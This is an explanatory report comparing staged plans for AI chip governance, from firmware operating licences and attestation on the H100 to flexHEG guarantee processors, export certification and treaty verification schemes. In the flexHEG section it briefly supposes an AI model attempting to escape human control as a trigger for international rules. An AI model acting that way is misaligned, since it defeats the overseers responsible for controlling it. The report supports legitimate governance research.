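# Staged roadmaps from firmware checks to purpose-built governance hardware in AI chips

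## What a staged roadmap is and what today's chips already provide

A staged roadmap is a plan for governing AI chips in steps. First, a government or chip maker adds a governance function, or first-stage check, to existing chips by changing their software or firmware or by attaching simple equipment. The check might estimate a chip's location or stop the chip when its permission to run has expired. Later, new chips include governance silicon, which is circuitry built specifically to verify or limit the chips' use.

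Two plans are examples of staged roadmaps. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, starts with firmware updates for exported chips and moves over later generations to chips that withstand physical tampering. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a firmware off-switch first, then thousands of small security blocks inside future chips. The dispute is over whether it is wise to deploy anything before the purpose-built governance hardware is ready.

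### Why governments want to check AI chips

An AI accelerator is a chip that performs very many simple arithmetic operations at once, which is most of the work of training and running a neural network. Many accelerators descend from graphics processors (GPUs), and the American company NVIDIA leads the market. Developers of the most advanced models connect thousands of these chips in data centres. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips as an example of the scale, and reports that the computing power used for the largest training runs is growing more than fourfold a year.

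AI chips are easier to regulate than data and algorithms, which anyone can copy at almost no cost. Chips are physical objects, and very few companies can produce leading ones. NVIDIA designs them, the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates them, and the Dutch firm ASML supplies much of the machinery. Rules about these chips also affect few others, because high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023.

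The demand for checks grew out of US export controls. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers them, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. But an export rule governs a sale, and chips can change hands afterwards. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) argues that the controls are broad because neither exporters nor officials can reliably tell who holds a chip after it is exported. If Washington suspects smuggling through a third country, its obvious remedy is to extend the controls to that country too. CNAS's earlier report described drawbacks of broad controls, including lost competitiveness for US firms and the risk that foreign buyers build supply chains without American parts. In October 2023 BIS asked for proposals on technical mechanisms that could help.

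Export control is the nearest-term use and probably not the last. A 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a treaty on AI development would need a way for rival states to confirm each other's figures. Catching smugglers requires knowing where a chip is or who has it, reporting rules require a trustworthy record of what it has done, and a treaty limit may require control over what it does next.

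### The security features of the H100

Much of the technology needed for a first-stage check is already on the market because cloud customers wanted it for other reasons. NVIDIA's 2023 flagship chip, the H100, is the usual example.

Firmware is the low-level code that runs on a chip's own controllers, beneath the operating system. Whoever controls the firmware controls much of what the chip will do, so manufacturers protect it with secure boot, a start-up step that blocks any firmware without the manufacturer's signature. NVIDIA signs each release with a private key, and the H100 verifies the signature at start-up, beginning from a root of trust, an on-chip component that the later steps rely on. According to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), the hardware then prevents changes to the loaded firmware until the next reset. NVIDIA says it introduced firmware authentication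 with the V100, encrypted and revocable firmware over the next two generations, and the on-chip root of trust with the H100.

If NVIDIA issued firmware with a new restriction, signature checks alone would not stop an owner from going back to the version without it, because the old release keeps its valid signature. Rollback protection prevents this with a counter that stores the lowest version number the chip may load and can only go up. The counter needs secure non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power and which the owner cannot rewrite. Fuses work because a burned fuse cannot be restored. NVIDIA already retires old versions. According to its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, NVIDIA does not support downgrading H100-generation servers from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier, though an unsupported downgrade may still be possible.

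Petrie (2024) argues in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* that the H100 probably has every feature essential to a governance scheme. NVIDIA's public product brief lists secure boot and rollback protection, and Petrie infers that the chip also has secure memory because rollback protection requires it. The amount of spare memory is unknown. Petrie guesses that tens or hundreds of bits are unused, which would limit how many permanent records a governance function could keep over a chip's lifetime.

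Attestation, the remaining feature, lets a chip prove things about itself to someone at a distance. For the H100 it works like this:

1. During manufacture NVIDIA burns a private identity key, different for every chip, into fuses. It keeps the matching public key and destroys all other copies of the private one.
2. At each full reset the chip derives a second key, the attestation key, and the identity key signs a certificate for it.
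3. A verifier sends a fresh random number of at least 128 bits.
4. The chip returns a report that contains this number together with measurements of its hardware, firmware and configuration, all under the signature of the attestation key.
5. NVIDIA's verification service confirms that the random number is new, that the certificates lead back to NVIDIA and remain valid, that the signature is genuine, and that the measurements match the company's reference values.

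The random number prevents an owner from recording one good report and sending it again every month. The verifier learns that the chip is genuine and which version of the code it is running, but not where the chip is or what its owner is computing. Petrie suggests adding the rollback counter's value to the report, so that a regulator could confirm that an owner had installed new firmware and could no longer return to the old.

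Nertney lists software attacks, rollback and basic physical attacks among the threats that the H100's protected mode addresses, and puts sophisticated physical attacks out of scope. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) sets the same limit for the following generation. The limit is sensible for the product's purpose. NVIDIA built these features for customers who rent a chip in someone else's data centre and want to keep the operator from reading their confidential data. The operator can switch the protected mode on or off. In governance, as O'Gara and colleagues observe, the possible attacker is the chip's user, who has the device in hand and as much time as they like. CNAS similarly concludes that commercial versions of these technologies need hardening before anyone relies on them to enforce export controls.

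### Four ways to modify an accelerator

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) are a proposal for auditable hardware that verifies claims about how AI developers use their chips. In *Part II* of a series on flexHEG, Petrie and Aarne (2025) distinguish four routes, using software, firmware, added hardware and new silicon. All four involve a trade-off between speed and security.

Software is the quickest option, and third parties can build it without redesigning the chip. A developer runs its training job inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of the processor, and keys in the hardware sign a record of the code and data that the job loaded. An auditor can then check the record against the logs. But the record covers only jobs that the developer chooses to run this way, and the same developer can run other software without the checks. Software can therefore support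 verification but cannot enforce a rule. Petrie and Aarne think this may be enough for domestic regulation, where a large effort to cheat would be hard to hide.

Firmware could limit a chip's use by halting it unless it periodically received an operating licence, a signed file that lets one particular chip do a set amount of work. Petrie estimates three months for a proof of concept, six for a sturdier version, and perhaps a year to deployment, including on chips that NVIDIA has already sold. However, this approach relies on whatever physical protection the chip already has. It also needs the manufacturer's cooperation, since secure boot blocks everyone else's code. Outsiders will find proprietary firmware hard to audit.

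Added hardware reduces that dependence on the chip designer. In the flexHEG design, a guarantee processor, a small auditable chip that monitors the accelerator, could sit in a spare expansion slot or replace the network card. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system that engineers could in principle assemble from off-the-shelf parts. That system's security depends on guards, access controls and inspection of the wiring. So an add-on can be quick to deploy and fairly secure if the owner lets inspectors into the building. Without that access, someone could detach it from the chip.

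New silicon offers the best protection, because signals that never leave the chip are much harder to interfere with, but it takes years to deploy. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to get the changes into all leading designs, and then 2.7 to 3.9 years, using figures from the research group Epoch AI, for older chips to drop out of frontier development. That makes 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer starts work, and longer if the stock of computing power grows more slowly than it did, because old chips would then matter for longer. This delay is the main argument for acting sooner. O'Gara and colleagues point out that every month of waiting adds to the pool of chips without any mechanism, so they especially value methods that fit existing hardware.

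### Three settings and two kinds of tamper protection

Whether a mechanism is secure depends on who is trying to defeat it. CNAS describes three settings, using "adversary" for anyone who tries to get around a mechanism, including an ordinary company evading a rule. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and strongly want to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid discovery. In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend very heavily and do not care whether they are discovered.

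Whether a firmware check that requires a fresh operating licence is enough depends on who holds the chips. It is enough for a cloud company in an allied country, which is unlikely to risk its contracts and reputation to avoid some paperwork. A distributor that secretly diverts chips may pay for a serious attempt to disable the check, but it also wants to keep buying chips next year, so the check needs to be combined with something that makes tampering visible. A government that has already seized the chips and will not admit inspectors loses nothing if the tampering becomes known, so the check may only delay it.

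*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* gives the logic of the middle case, following the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Let *p* be the probability of detection, *C* the cost of being caught and *G* the gain from cheating. Cheating does not pay when

*p* × *C* > *G*.

A mechanism that attackers can defeat may still deter them if *p* and *C* are high enough. When *C* is nearly zero, as it is for an open adversary, even certain detection will not deter an attack, and only the mechanism's strength matters.

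Tamper protection comes in two kinds that correspond to this difference. A tamper-evident device raises *p* because physical interference leaves traces that an inspector can find. It does not have to work perfectly on every chip, because one chip cannot train a frontier model and cheating that matters usually involves many. If an owner has altered 1 per cent of a large stock and the seals show it reliably, an inspector who examines 300 chips at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip (1 − 0.99^300). If the owner has altered only one chip in 10,000, the chance is 3 per cent.

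A tamper-responsive device reacts to interference by erasing its keys or disabling itself, without waiting for an inspector. Petrie and Aarne argue that tamper evidence is enough for claims about past use, but that a guarantee about future use needs a tamper response, since otherwise the owner can break the guarantee openly and keep a working chip. Manufacturers sell tamper-responsive enclosures for cryptographic equipment, and in April 2025 four such products held the highest rating under the US standard, FIPS 140. Adapting these enclosures to AI accelerators would be harder. An accelerator draws hundreds of watts, all of which must escape through the enclosure as heat, and in a cluster of thousands of chips even rare false alarms would interrupt training.

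### Two hypotheses about the first stage

Supporters and critics of an early start can agree on everything so far and still expect opposite results. Both could be partly right, because the same check could improve procedures in allied data centres and drive buyers away elsewhere.

Under the stepping-stone hypothesis, a manufacturer releases a first-stage check on chips already in use. Operators and regulators learn from it how often legitimate chips stop by mistake, how long approvals take and who should hold the signing keys. Meanwhile, officials settle legal routines, such as who may apply for permission and on what grounds a regulator may refuse it. If the check runs without incident, the parties have some reason to trust the arrangement and one another. Once the rules are written and customers are used to them, chip designers face less risk in investing in governance hardware, so better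 hardware arrives sooner than if everyone had waited. Petrie makes the central claim, that a firmware version now could speed up a secure hardware version later because the legal requirements and approval process would carry over.

The lock-in hypothesis starts with the same release. The check raises few alarms, so officials overestimate its strength and approve exports or sign agreements that only a stronger mechanism would justify. Companies write software, contracts and inspection procedures around the early design, which makes it more expensive to replace. The weak version becomes the standard and persists even though a better one exists, which is called lock-in. The hypothesis also predicts that foreign buyers will see that an American company can change what their chips do through an update, and will suspect surveillance or a remote switch-off. They switch to domestic suppliers earlier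 than they otherwise would, and by the time governance silicon is ready, a growing share of the world's accelerators comes from firms that have no reason to include it.

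## The main proposals compared stage by stage

The published plans come from two groups. American think tanks that work on export controls want to keep chips away from particular buyers, so they begin with the chips that American firms sell abroad. Treaty researchers want rival governments to be able to check each other, and most begin with inspectors and measuring equipment outside the chip. The flexHEG plan starts in commercial data centres and ends with a treaty.

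### Firmware licences first: CNAS and RAND

CNAS published its plan in January 2024, three months after BIS asked for proposals. In the first stage, chip makers would send exported AI chips a firmware update containing an early version of the operating licence, and renewals would depend on the buyer complying with the export licence. CNAS suggests this only as an extra precaution for sales that officials have already planned to places where diversion is likely. That limit matters because the lock-in hypothesis starts with officials approving exports that only a stronger mechanism would justify. If the check plays no part in approving a sale, its failure does much less harm.

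Next, manufacturers would make the chips tamper-evident, and inspectors would visit occasionally to look for signs of interference. Later generations would be hard enough to tamper with that inspections would seldom be needed. By that point, every high-performance data-centre AI chip would contain a security module, a protected circuit that stops the chip from working unless its firmware and software are valid and up to date and, where the rules require one, it has a current operating licence. If someone found a flaw, owners would therefore have to install the corrected firmware to keep using their chips. CNAS adds that governments could put the module into all leading chips and leave the licence function unused until they needed it.

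CNAS estimates that leading firms could close the gaps with 18 months to four years of serious engineering, most of it on tamper protection. It gives no dates for the separate stages, and the estimate does not include the years that older chips would stay in use.

Testing moves the plan forward. CNAS wants the Commerce Department to grade export licences by security feature, so that a better-protected chip could go to riskier destinations. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would run red-teaming, in which experts try to break a system with its owner's permission, and pay outsiders who report flaws. CNAS suggests starting with a public prize for finding weaknesses in the security features of chips already on sale.

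The incentive for manufacturers is modelled on vaccine policy, where governments have promised to buy a vaccine if a company develops one. The Commerce Department would promise firms access to export markets if they built a specified set of features. For example, it could agree not to extend controls to new countries, or to drop its presumption against licences for lower-risk customers in China. This costs the taxpayer nothing, since the reward is revenue that the controls would otherwise take away. But the promise motivates firms only if they can rely on it, so the department would find it awkward to withdraw access after red-teamers had found a flaw, which could make an early design hard to abandon.

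In the same month Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, answered BIS's request more directly in a working paper. It covers offline licensing (another name for the operating licence) and a limit on how fast chips can exchange data. The thousands of chips in a large training run must constantly send each other updates. If a chip can communicate at full speed only with a fixed group of others, its owner can still run finished models but cannot efficiently combine many groups for one big training run. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and an outside connection fast enough for a model's text output but too slow for training updates.

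By December 2024, CNAS had moved its suggested starting point from a check that can stop a chip to one that reports where the chip is, though its two papers are compatible. In a working paper that month, it recommended that policymakers begin with mechanisms they could implement immediately, such as checking which country a chip is in, and fund research on mechanisms with higher stakes. CNAS warned that rushing without research and testing could force a bad tradeoff between security and usability. It also favoured bandwidth limits that the exporter could adjust after sale, so that a whole generation of hardware would not depend on one view of how developers train models.

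### FlexHEG: a guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

FlexHEG is the most ambitious of the designs. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, would place each AI chip and its memory in a sealed enclosure with a guarantee processor, which would sit between the AI chip and everything else. The processor could read the data and instructions passing in both directions, and encrypt and sign whatever leaves. Its design would be open source, so a government that distrusted the AI chip could still examine the processor that checks it. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving the processor roughly enough power to recheck the work of one of the 192 main computing blocks in NVIDIA's Blackwell chip, so that it could test samples of the AI chip's work without repeating all of it.

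Suppose that a developer wants to prove that it trained a model with fewer than 10^26 operations:

1. Each guarantee processor counts the operations that its own chip contributed to a partial result, and signs a receipt.
2. The receipt travels with the partial result to the next chip, whose guarantee processor adds its own count.
3. At the end, a guarantee processor traces the receipts back to the start of training and adds them up.
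4. It signs a short statement that the total was below 10^26.

The regulator sees only the last statement, not the exact total, the code or the data. Proving that a developer has *not* secretly trained a larger model is harder, because the receipts must account for the whole capacity of the developer's data centres, including the hours when chips were idle.

The enclosure is tamper-responsive. If its sensors detect an intrusion, it erases the secrets on both chips, including the key that signs claims. Buyers or regulators could also choose to have the enclosure burn fuses on the AI chip, permanently disabling the chip. Petrie and colleagues keep the sensors and the response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger the destruction remotely.

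The guarantee processor can only verify claims, or it can also enforce rules by blocking work that breaks them. Anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states could hold the power to change the rules. Petrie and Aarne describe a scheme in which the processor accepts an update only if enough of the named parties, say three out of five, have signed it. The parties could make updates compulsory by requiring the chip to have a new licence every three months or so, with each licence stating the oldest version of the rules that the chip may run.

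#### Why the authors gave up part of the original design

David "davidad" Dalrymple conceived flexHEG as a near-perfect mechanism. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) lists two essential conditions. Even highly sophisticated tampering should offer no technically viable way to bypass the check and keep the device working, and decision-makers should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. In his full vision, the chips would enforce an internationally agreed set of rules by themselves and report nothing to anyone. Authorities would not need to know who owned a chip. The rules would also restrict future rules, so that no update could add surveillance.

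Dalrymple co-wrote the 2025 overview with three others, and they now think that early versions could not work this way. A chip cannot observe intentions, and defenders and attackers may search for the same flaws in a computer system, so authorities will sometimes need information from outside the chip. Nobody could justify trusting the hardware as flawless before it had been widely used, so inspectors would have to visit from time to time, and someone would have to keep a register of owners and locations. To restrict future updates, engineers would need a formal definition of something as vague as a "backdoor", and a bottom layer of firmware that nobody could ever correct. Some states might also regard binding rules inside their chips as a violation of sovereignty.

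These concessions explain why flexHEG became a staged plan. Its authors accepted that trust in the hardware would have to come from experience, so they needed an early version for people to gain experience with.

#### The path from commercial security to a treaty

Petrie and colleagues offer a hypothetical sequence that begins with features customers already want. Cloud companies and AI developers need to keep their models secret, so chips offer confidential computing, the general name for features like the H100's protected mode. Amazon is also adding its own network cards to encrypt traffic between its servers, and a card of this kind could act as the guarantee processor for a whole server. Physical protection might be only locks, seals, sensors and cameras, plus a system that wipes its memory when the sensors detect an unauthorised visitor. The likely adversary at this stage is a thief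 or a disloyal employee.

Governments would then make good practice a legal requirement for certain uses. The proposal's example is the AI Diffusion Framework, a US rule of January 2025 that demanded extra security from some foreign data centres. The Commerce Department announced four months later that it would rescind the rule, so this step now needs a different one.

The international stage would begin after a political trigger, such as a serious case of malicious use, the discovery that a new model has dangerous hacking abilities, or a model's attempt to escape human control. Governments would extend the existing system to the leading developers' data centres and soon afterwards to others. Rivals could not fully trust this system because they had not watched the chips being made, so they would treat it as a stopgap. Their experts would review the design documents and source code together,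 take sample components apart to check them against the documents, and place the relevant chip factories under observation. They would then agree on a new design. Until it was ready, inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and ordinary espionage would help compensate for flaws in the existing system.

This plan works out the stepping-stone hypothesis in detail, and its weak point is the move to the international stage. Governments would have to rely on the early hardware when a crisis came, even if testing was unfinished. Petrie and colleagues write that earlier tests would "hopefully have built up enough trust", and the plan depends heavily on this. Coverage is also a problem because, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out, the full mechanisms would mainly go into new chips, so older ones would run for years with partial guarantees or none.

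#### The research plan

Petrie and Aarne also set out what an independent team could do with $10 million to $100 million, without waiting for a chip maker to take the lead. They divide the work into four projects:

1. **A tamper-evident enclosure** that operators could fit in existing data centres, adapted from seals, locks and camera systems. This would take 2 to 10 person-years, with usable results in one to three years.
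2. **A trustworthy guarantee processor.** Studying whether existing network cards could do the job would take 2 to 4 person-years, and designing an open-source circuit for future hardware another 10 to 40.
3. **An accurate record of computation.** Engineers need a precise language for describing what many chips do together, and a way to check that the chips really did it. This would take about 20 person-years, plus about 4 for tools that translate ordinary AI software into the new language.
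4. **Automatic checks of the record.** Simple ones, such as counting operations or linked chips, would take 4 person-years. Harder ones, such as detecting whether a developer used reinforcement learning, would take 10 or more.

The estimates total roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining the four results. The low end of the budget, $10 million, looks thin because it would leave less than $200,000 per person-year even if manufacturing test chips cost nothing. The projects also depend on one another, although teams could start on much of the work in parallel. Automatic checks need an accurate record, the record needs a trustworthy processor, and the processor needs physical protection.

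Petrie and Aarne think the parts could be deployed within two to four years, through a firmware update or added components, if they fit easily into current data centres. Otherwise the project would face the same delay as new silicon, 3.7 to 7.9 years. They aimed to be ready for the large data centres of 2027, but a project that began when they published in April 2025 would have met that goal only on the fastest schedule.

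The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has proposed a similar programme with a single budget. IFP estimates that about $30 million over three years would produce a prototype that works in realistic conditions. Industry would then complete the development, building to open specifications. IFP doubts that companies would do the early work unprompted, because none has the right mix of skills and incentives, and the public safety benefits would go mostly to others.

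### Certification as a condition of export: the IFP proposal

IFP's plan for export controls moves much faster. Tao Burga, a fellow at the institute, argues in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* that BIS should set tighter limits on powerful chips without security features than on those with them. The proposal targets an exception in the diffusion framework that let a company in a partly restricted country import up to 1,700 H100-equivalent chips a year, worth about $42.5 million, without a licence. The exception had no limit for the country as a whole, so a smuggler could import more by setting up more companies. Burga would cut the allowance to 200 chips in less trusted destinations, and keep 1,700 for chips with a new High Security certificate from BIS.

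The draft rule sets two dates. From 60 days after publication, a chip could qualify if the exporter and BIS could regularly verify, perhaps monthly, that nobody had moved it to a forbidden destination. Servers at known locations would check this by sending the chip messages and timing its replies. The deadline is short because current chips already have the necessary functions. From ten months after publication, a chip could qualify through features that make it much less useful for prohibited purposes, particularly in the wrong country, such as a revocable operating licence or a limit on bandwidth between chips. Both kinds of features must resist or reveal tampering, and defeating them on each additional chip should add to an attacker's costs.

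The ten-month date marks when BIS would begin to accept applications based on these mechanisms, and is not a forecast of when they will be ready. Burga accepts that some may need years of research before anyone can implement them securely. The draft joins the two kinds of feature with "and/or", so a chip that reports its location might never need to add performance limits. A manufacturer that found location checks sufficient for its sales would have little reason to go further unless BIS raised the standard.

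BIS would certify each chip model once, without examining every shipment. The manufacturer would have to prove that its mechanism worked, for instance by paying independent experts to attack it, and immediately report any evidence of successful tampering. BIS could revoke the certificate if a mechanism or a chip model no longer met the requirements.

Burga would offer this route only to allied and neutral countries that already face restrictions, not to China or Russia, because all such mechanisms carry some risk of circumvention, especially by a determined state. CNAS, by contrast, listed easier licences for lower-risk Chinese customers among the rewards that Commerce might offer.

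Burga offers several answers to the worry about weak early designs. BIS would state security goals and judge each application, so a badly written technical specification could not bind it later. The proposal also avoids a blanket mandate, which could force companies to install features that were not yet commercially viable. Burga's main argument is that the restrictions would be no looser than before even if the certified mechanisms turned out to be easy to defeat, because the proposal tightens controls on ordinary chips and gives certified chips only the allowance that all chips already had.

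That last argument holds for export volumes, but it depends on the rules in force when Burga made it. With the diffusion framework on its way out, a revived proposal would need a new baseline. If officials used certification to justify additional exports, a broken mechanism would leave the controls looser than if there had been no certification. Revoking certification would stop further sales under the higher allowance, but the draft has no provision for taking back chips already delivered. BIS would also need the expertise to judge applications. Burga describes the agency as chronically short of money and staff and suggests that other departments help.

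### Starting outside the chip: plans for international agreements

Under a treaty between the United States and China, each side would have to worry about chips designed by the other side's companies, as well as about how the other side uses them. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) deliberately assume difficult conditions in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They assume that developers can train large models across many small data centres, that algorithms improve quickly, and that the rules apply even to militaries and intelligence agencies.

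Under these assumptions, new governance functions inside the chip are a poor place to begin. They might need the cooperation of companies such as NVIDIA and Huawei, and the new chips would take several years to make up a meaningful share of the total. Inspectors also cannot verify the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. Equipment outside the chip avoids much of this difficulty. It does not need the most advanced manufacturing, so rivals could produce it together in an older factory. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and deploy it in as little as several months.

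The scheme uses cryptographic commitments, which are short strings that fix a piece of data without revealing it. While a data centre operates, its equipment produces commitments for the code and data in use. The operator later takes the code and data to a neutral data centre that both governments jointly built and guard. Software there checks whether they match the earlier commitments and whether the computation followed the rules, and only the result of these checks leaves the site. The commitments could come from the confidential-computing features on existing chips or from new devices in the network. Harack and colleagues suggest using both, since a flaw in one would not necessarily affect the other.

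Their figure of several months covers only the devices. They think the full system, which includes the neutral data centre and inspection of all the relevant hardware, could work within a few years if governments made a serious effort. They rate rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of such effort, and acknowledge many unanswered questions about the cost and difficulty of installing network devices at scale.

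Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect large violations without the others:

- security features built into AI chips;
- network taps, which record samples of the data that chips exchange;
- sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use;
- programmes for whistleblowers;
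- interviews with staff;
- the work of national intelligence agencies.

The power sensors give a crude but useful measurement. Inspectors first rerun random parts of the declared work on their own secure computers to confirm that the declarations are accurate. They then estimate from power use how much work the data centre did in total. If the declared jobs account for only 70 per cent of that total, the operator has to explain the rest. The method doesn't require trusting the chips, but a small undeclared project could hide within its margin of error. Network taps give more detail, although the strongest versions would require new designs for the networking hardware next to the chips.

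Baker and colleagues' assessment implies an order, though they do not set out a timetable. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, so states could use them on short notice. Taps and sensors could then be added to existing chips, perhaps in very large numbers, since precise measurement might take one device for every accelerator. Dependable on-chip features would come last, because researchers have repeatedly defeated hardware security features from leading chip makers, and manufacturers usually cannot repair a flaw in a finished chip. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

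They also give the clearest technical reason in any of the plans for replacing the early equipment even if it works. Developers need less and less computing power to reach a given level of ability, while the total supply keeps growing. A 5 per cent error that would be harmless now could later hide enough computation to train a dangerous model. Monitoring from outside therefore suits only the early years of an agreement, unless society becomes better at withstanding harmful AI.

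The plan from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) depends most on access to buildings. Scher and Thiergart assume that well-resourced states will try to cheat, and doubt that existing chips could withstand them. Governments could immediately send inspectors to count chips and install cameras that show whether any are removed. For closer monitoring, engineers could add a secure processor and a tamper-protected enclosure to existing chips, following the flexHEG approach. Scher and Thiergart think one version could be designed and tested in less than two years. They say most of the other mechanisms need years of research, and argue that more physical access can often make up for missing technology.

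MIRI's later treaty work keeps this order. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes stages leading from present conditions to a full agreement, and ways to find existing chips and monitor them. Under the notes to a draft article on chip consolidation, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, countries would move nearly all AI chips, and every cluster above a small size, into monitored facilities as an early step. Intelligence agencies probably already know where the large data centres are, so rivals could check this without adding any function to the chips. It is politically difficult, because a government must let foreign inspectors into some of its most valuable buildings.

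### Where the plans disagree

| Plan | First stage | Later stages | Adversary | Timing | What brings the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, January 2024 | Operating licences in firmware on exported chips | Tamper evidence with inspections, then hardened security modules in new chips | Companies that divert chips, then hostile states | 18 months to 4 years of engineering | Red-team results and better access to export markets |
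| FlexHEG: Petrie and colleagues | Confidential computing, custom network cards, seals and cameras | Legal requirement, then an internationally vetted design | Thieves and insiders, then states | 2 to 4 years if the parts fit current data centres | Regulation, then an AI incident or shared alarm |
| IFP: Burga | Location checks on chips for partly restricted countries | Performance limits | Smugglers; no exports to China or Russia | 60 days, then 10 months | Fixed dates and BIS certification |
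| Oxford: Harack and colleagues | Existing confidential computing, new network devices and a neutral data centre | Both methods in parallel | States | Months for devices, a few years for the system | Political will |
| RAND: Baker and colleagues | Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Taps and sensors, then dependable on-chip features | States | No fixed dates | Research progress and shrinking room for error |
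| MIRI: Scher and Thiergart | Inspectors and cameras | Processors and enclosures added to existing chips | States | Inspections at once; under 2 years to design and test one enclosure system | Agreement between governments |

Some of these differences exist only because the proposals address different problems. An American exporter wants the check on the chip because it trusts the American chip and cannot enter the buyer's building. Treaty inspectors can enter the building but may distrust everything inside the chip, so they want the check outside it. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes an extreme version of the treaty approach that needs no chip trusted by both sides.

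The plans differ on the value of the security features already on chips. Harack and colleagues think these features could quickly bring an important share of the world's AI computing under verification. Baker and colleagues expect the features on current and next-generation chips to be inadequate against a state, although they acknowledge that these may prove good enough. An agreement that relied on them could therefore start sooner but also fail sooner. An outside device is also easier to replace, since a government that finds a flaw in a network tap can replace the tap and keep the accelerators.

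The proposals also differ on whether the first stage should enforce rules or only verify compliance. CNAS's firmware licence enforces them, because a chip stops working if its licence is not renewed. Burga would begin with location reports, and the treaty plans mostly gather evidence and leave the response to governments. Enforcement is attractive against open adversaries, whom detection alone does not deter. But its mistakes do more damage, since a wrongly refused licence can halt a data centre, while a sensor's false alarm leads only to awkward questions. Current technology also favours verification. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorted 20 mechanisms by feasibility and found that most of the readily available ones monitor chips or support administrative enforcement, while hardware off-switches were still in research.

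Verification alone is enough only if someone acts on the result. A location check that shows 500 chips in the wrong country has little effect if the exporter keeps supplying the distributor. Whether to rely on verification alone therefore depends partly on how likely officials are to follow up, which depends less on the chip design than on the agency's budget and the government's willingness to offend a customer.

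The remaining dispute is over who can revoke authorisation. CNAS would have the manufacturer or a regulator renew licences, and under Burga's proposal BIS could also withdraw a chip model's certificate. That leaves control with one government and its companies, which an ally may accept but a rival would find much harder to accept. FlexHEG could require signatures from several states. Baker and colleagues describe a compromise in which the monitored country uses a small set of authorised machines to issue operating licences to its own chips. The other side watches those machines, so it learns of every licence but cannot refuse one.

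A quick firmware release can hardly begin with shared control, because secure boot lets the manufacturer replace any rule the firmware applies. A flexHEG update could later give control to a wider group by changing who must approve future updates. But whoever already holds that power would have to agree to the change, and Petrie and colleagues see little guarantee that those who set the rules would choose to limit their own power.

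## What carries over from a firmware licence to one built into silicon

The operating licence offers the clearest test of the stepping-stone hypothesis because James Petrie has published a design for each stage, the firmware version in 2024 and the silicon version in 2025. Comparing them part by part suggests how much of the early work a regulator could keep.

### The firmware licence

In Petrie's 2024 design, the licence is a small file with three entries: the number of clock cycles the chip may run, the chip's identity number, and the licence's serial number. The regulator signs the file with a private key. The matching public key is part of the firmware, so the manufacturer's signature on the firmware protects the key from alteration.

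A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that paces a chip's circuits. Petrie counts cycles because every AI chip can already count them and because they roughly track running time, which is easy to write into a rule. Cycles measure work only crudely, but his aim is only to switch a chip on or off. Chips probably have several clocks, so the firmware could compare them and cancel the remaining allowance if they disagree.

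After secure boot, the design works as follows:

1. The firmware searches the chip's permanent memory for a licence. It accepts one only if the chip number matches, the serial number is higher than any used before, the allowance is a sensible figure and the regulator's signature is genuine.
2. It records the serial number in secure memory, so that the licence cannot work twice, and adds the allowance to a usage meter.
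3. The meter counts down while the chip runs.
4. At zero the chip halts and the firmware searches for another licence. If there is none, the chip sends an error message and does no computing until the owner supplies one.

Owners could load several licences in advance to avoid interruptions. To renew, they would send the regulator their chips' identity numbers and any required details about use and location, by email or through a website. The regulator would sign the new licences, and the manufacturer could distribute them from its existing servers. Petrie would not let manufacturers approve licences, because they might do so too readily to avoid the bad publicity of refusing a customer. Owners might also save up licences in case approvals stop, so the regulator could require each chip to provide signed evidence that it had used its earlier ones.

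Petrie's best-case estimate for deploying the firmware version is one year. He thinks the change is probably simpler than the limit on cryptocurrency mining that NVIDIA added to some chips in 2021, but warns that it is hard to estimate the time without unpublished details of the chips. He estimates two to four years for a hardware version, citing CNAS's roadmap. In 2024, before he had designed the hardware, he also predicted that licences for the two versions could be "structured identically", so that one authorisation process would serve both.

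### How long a licence lasts

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles. At 1.7 GHz, or 1.7 billion cycles a second, it lasts

10^15 ÷ (1.7 × 10^9) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days.

The length varies with the chip's clock speed. NVIDIA lists a base clock of 1,125 MHz and a boost clock of 1,755 MHz for one version of the H100, which gives a range of about 6.6 to 10.3 days of continuous running.

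Licence length determines how quickly a regulator can halt chips in an emergency. After it stops issuing licences, it must wait for those already loaded to run out. That takes about a week with licences of this size and up to a month with monthly ones, or longer if owners have several in reserve. Shorter licences therefore give the regulator more control, but existing chips may not have enough memory for them.

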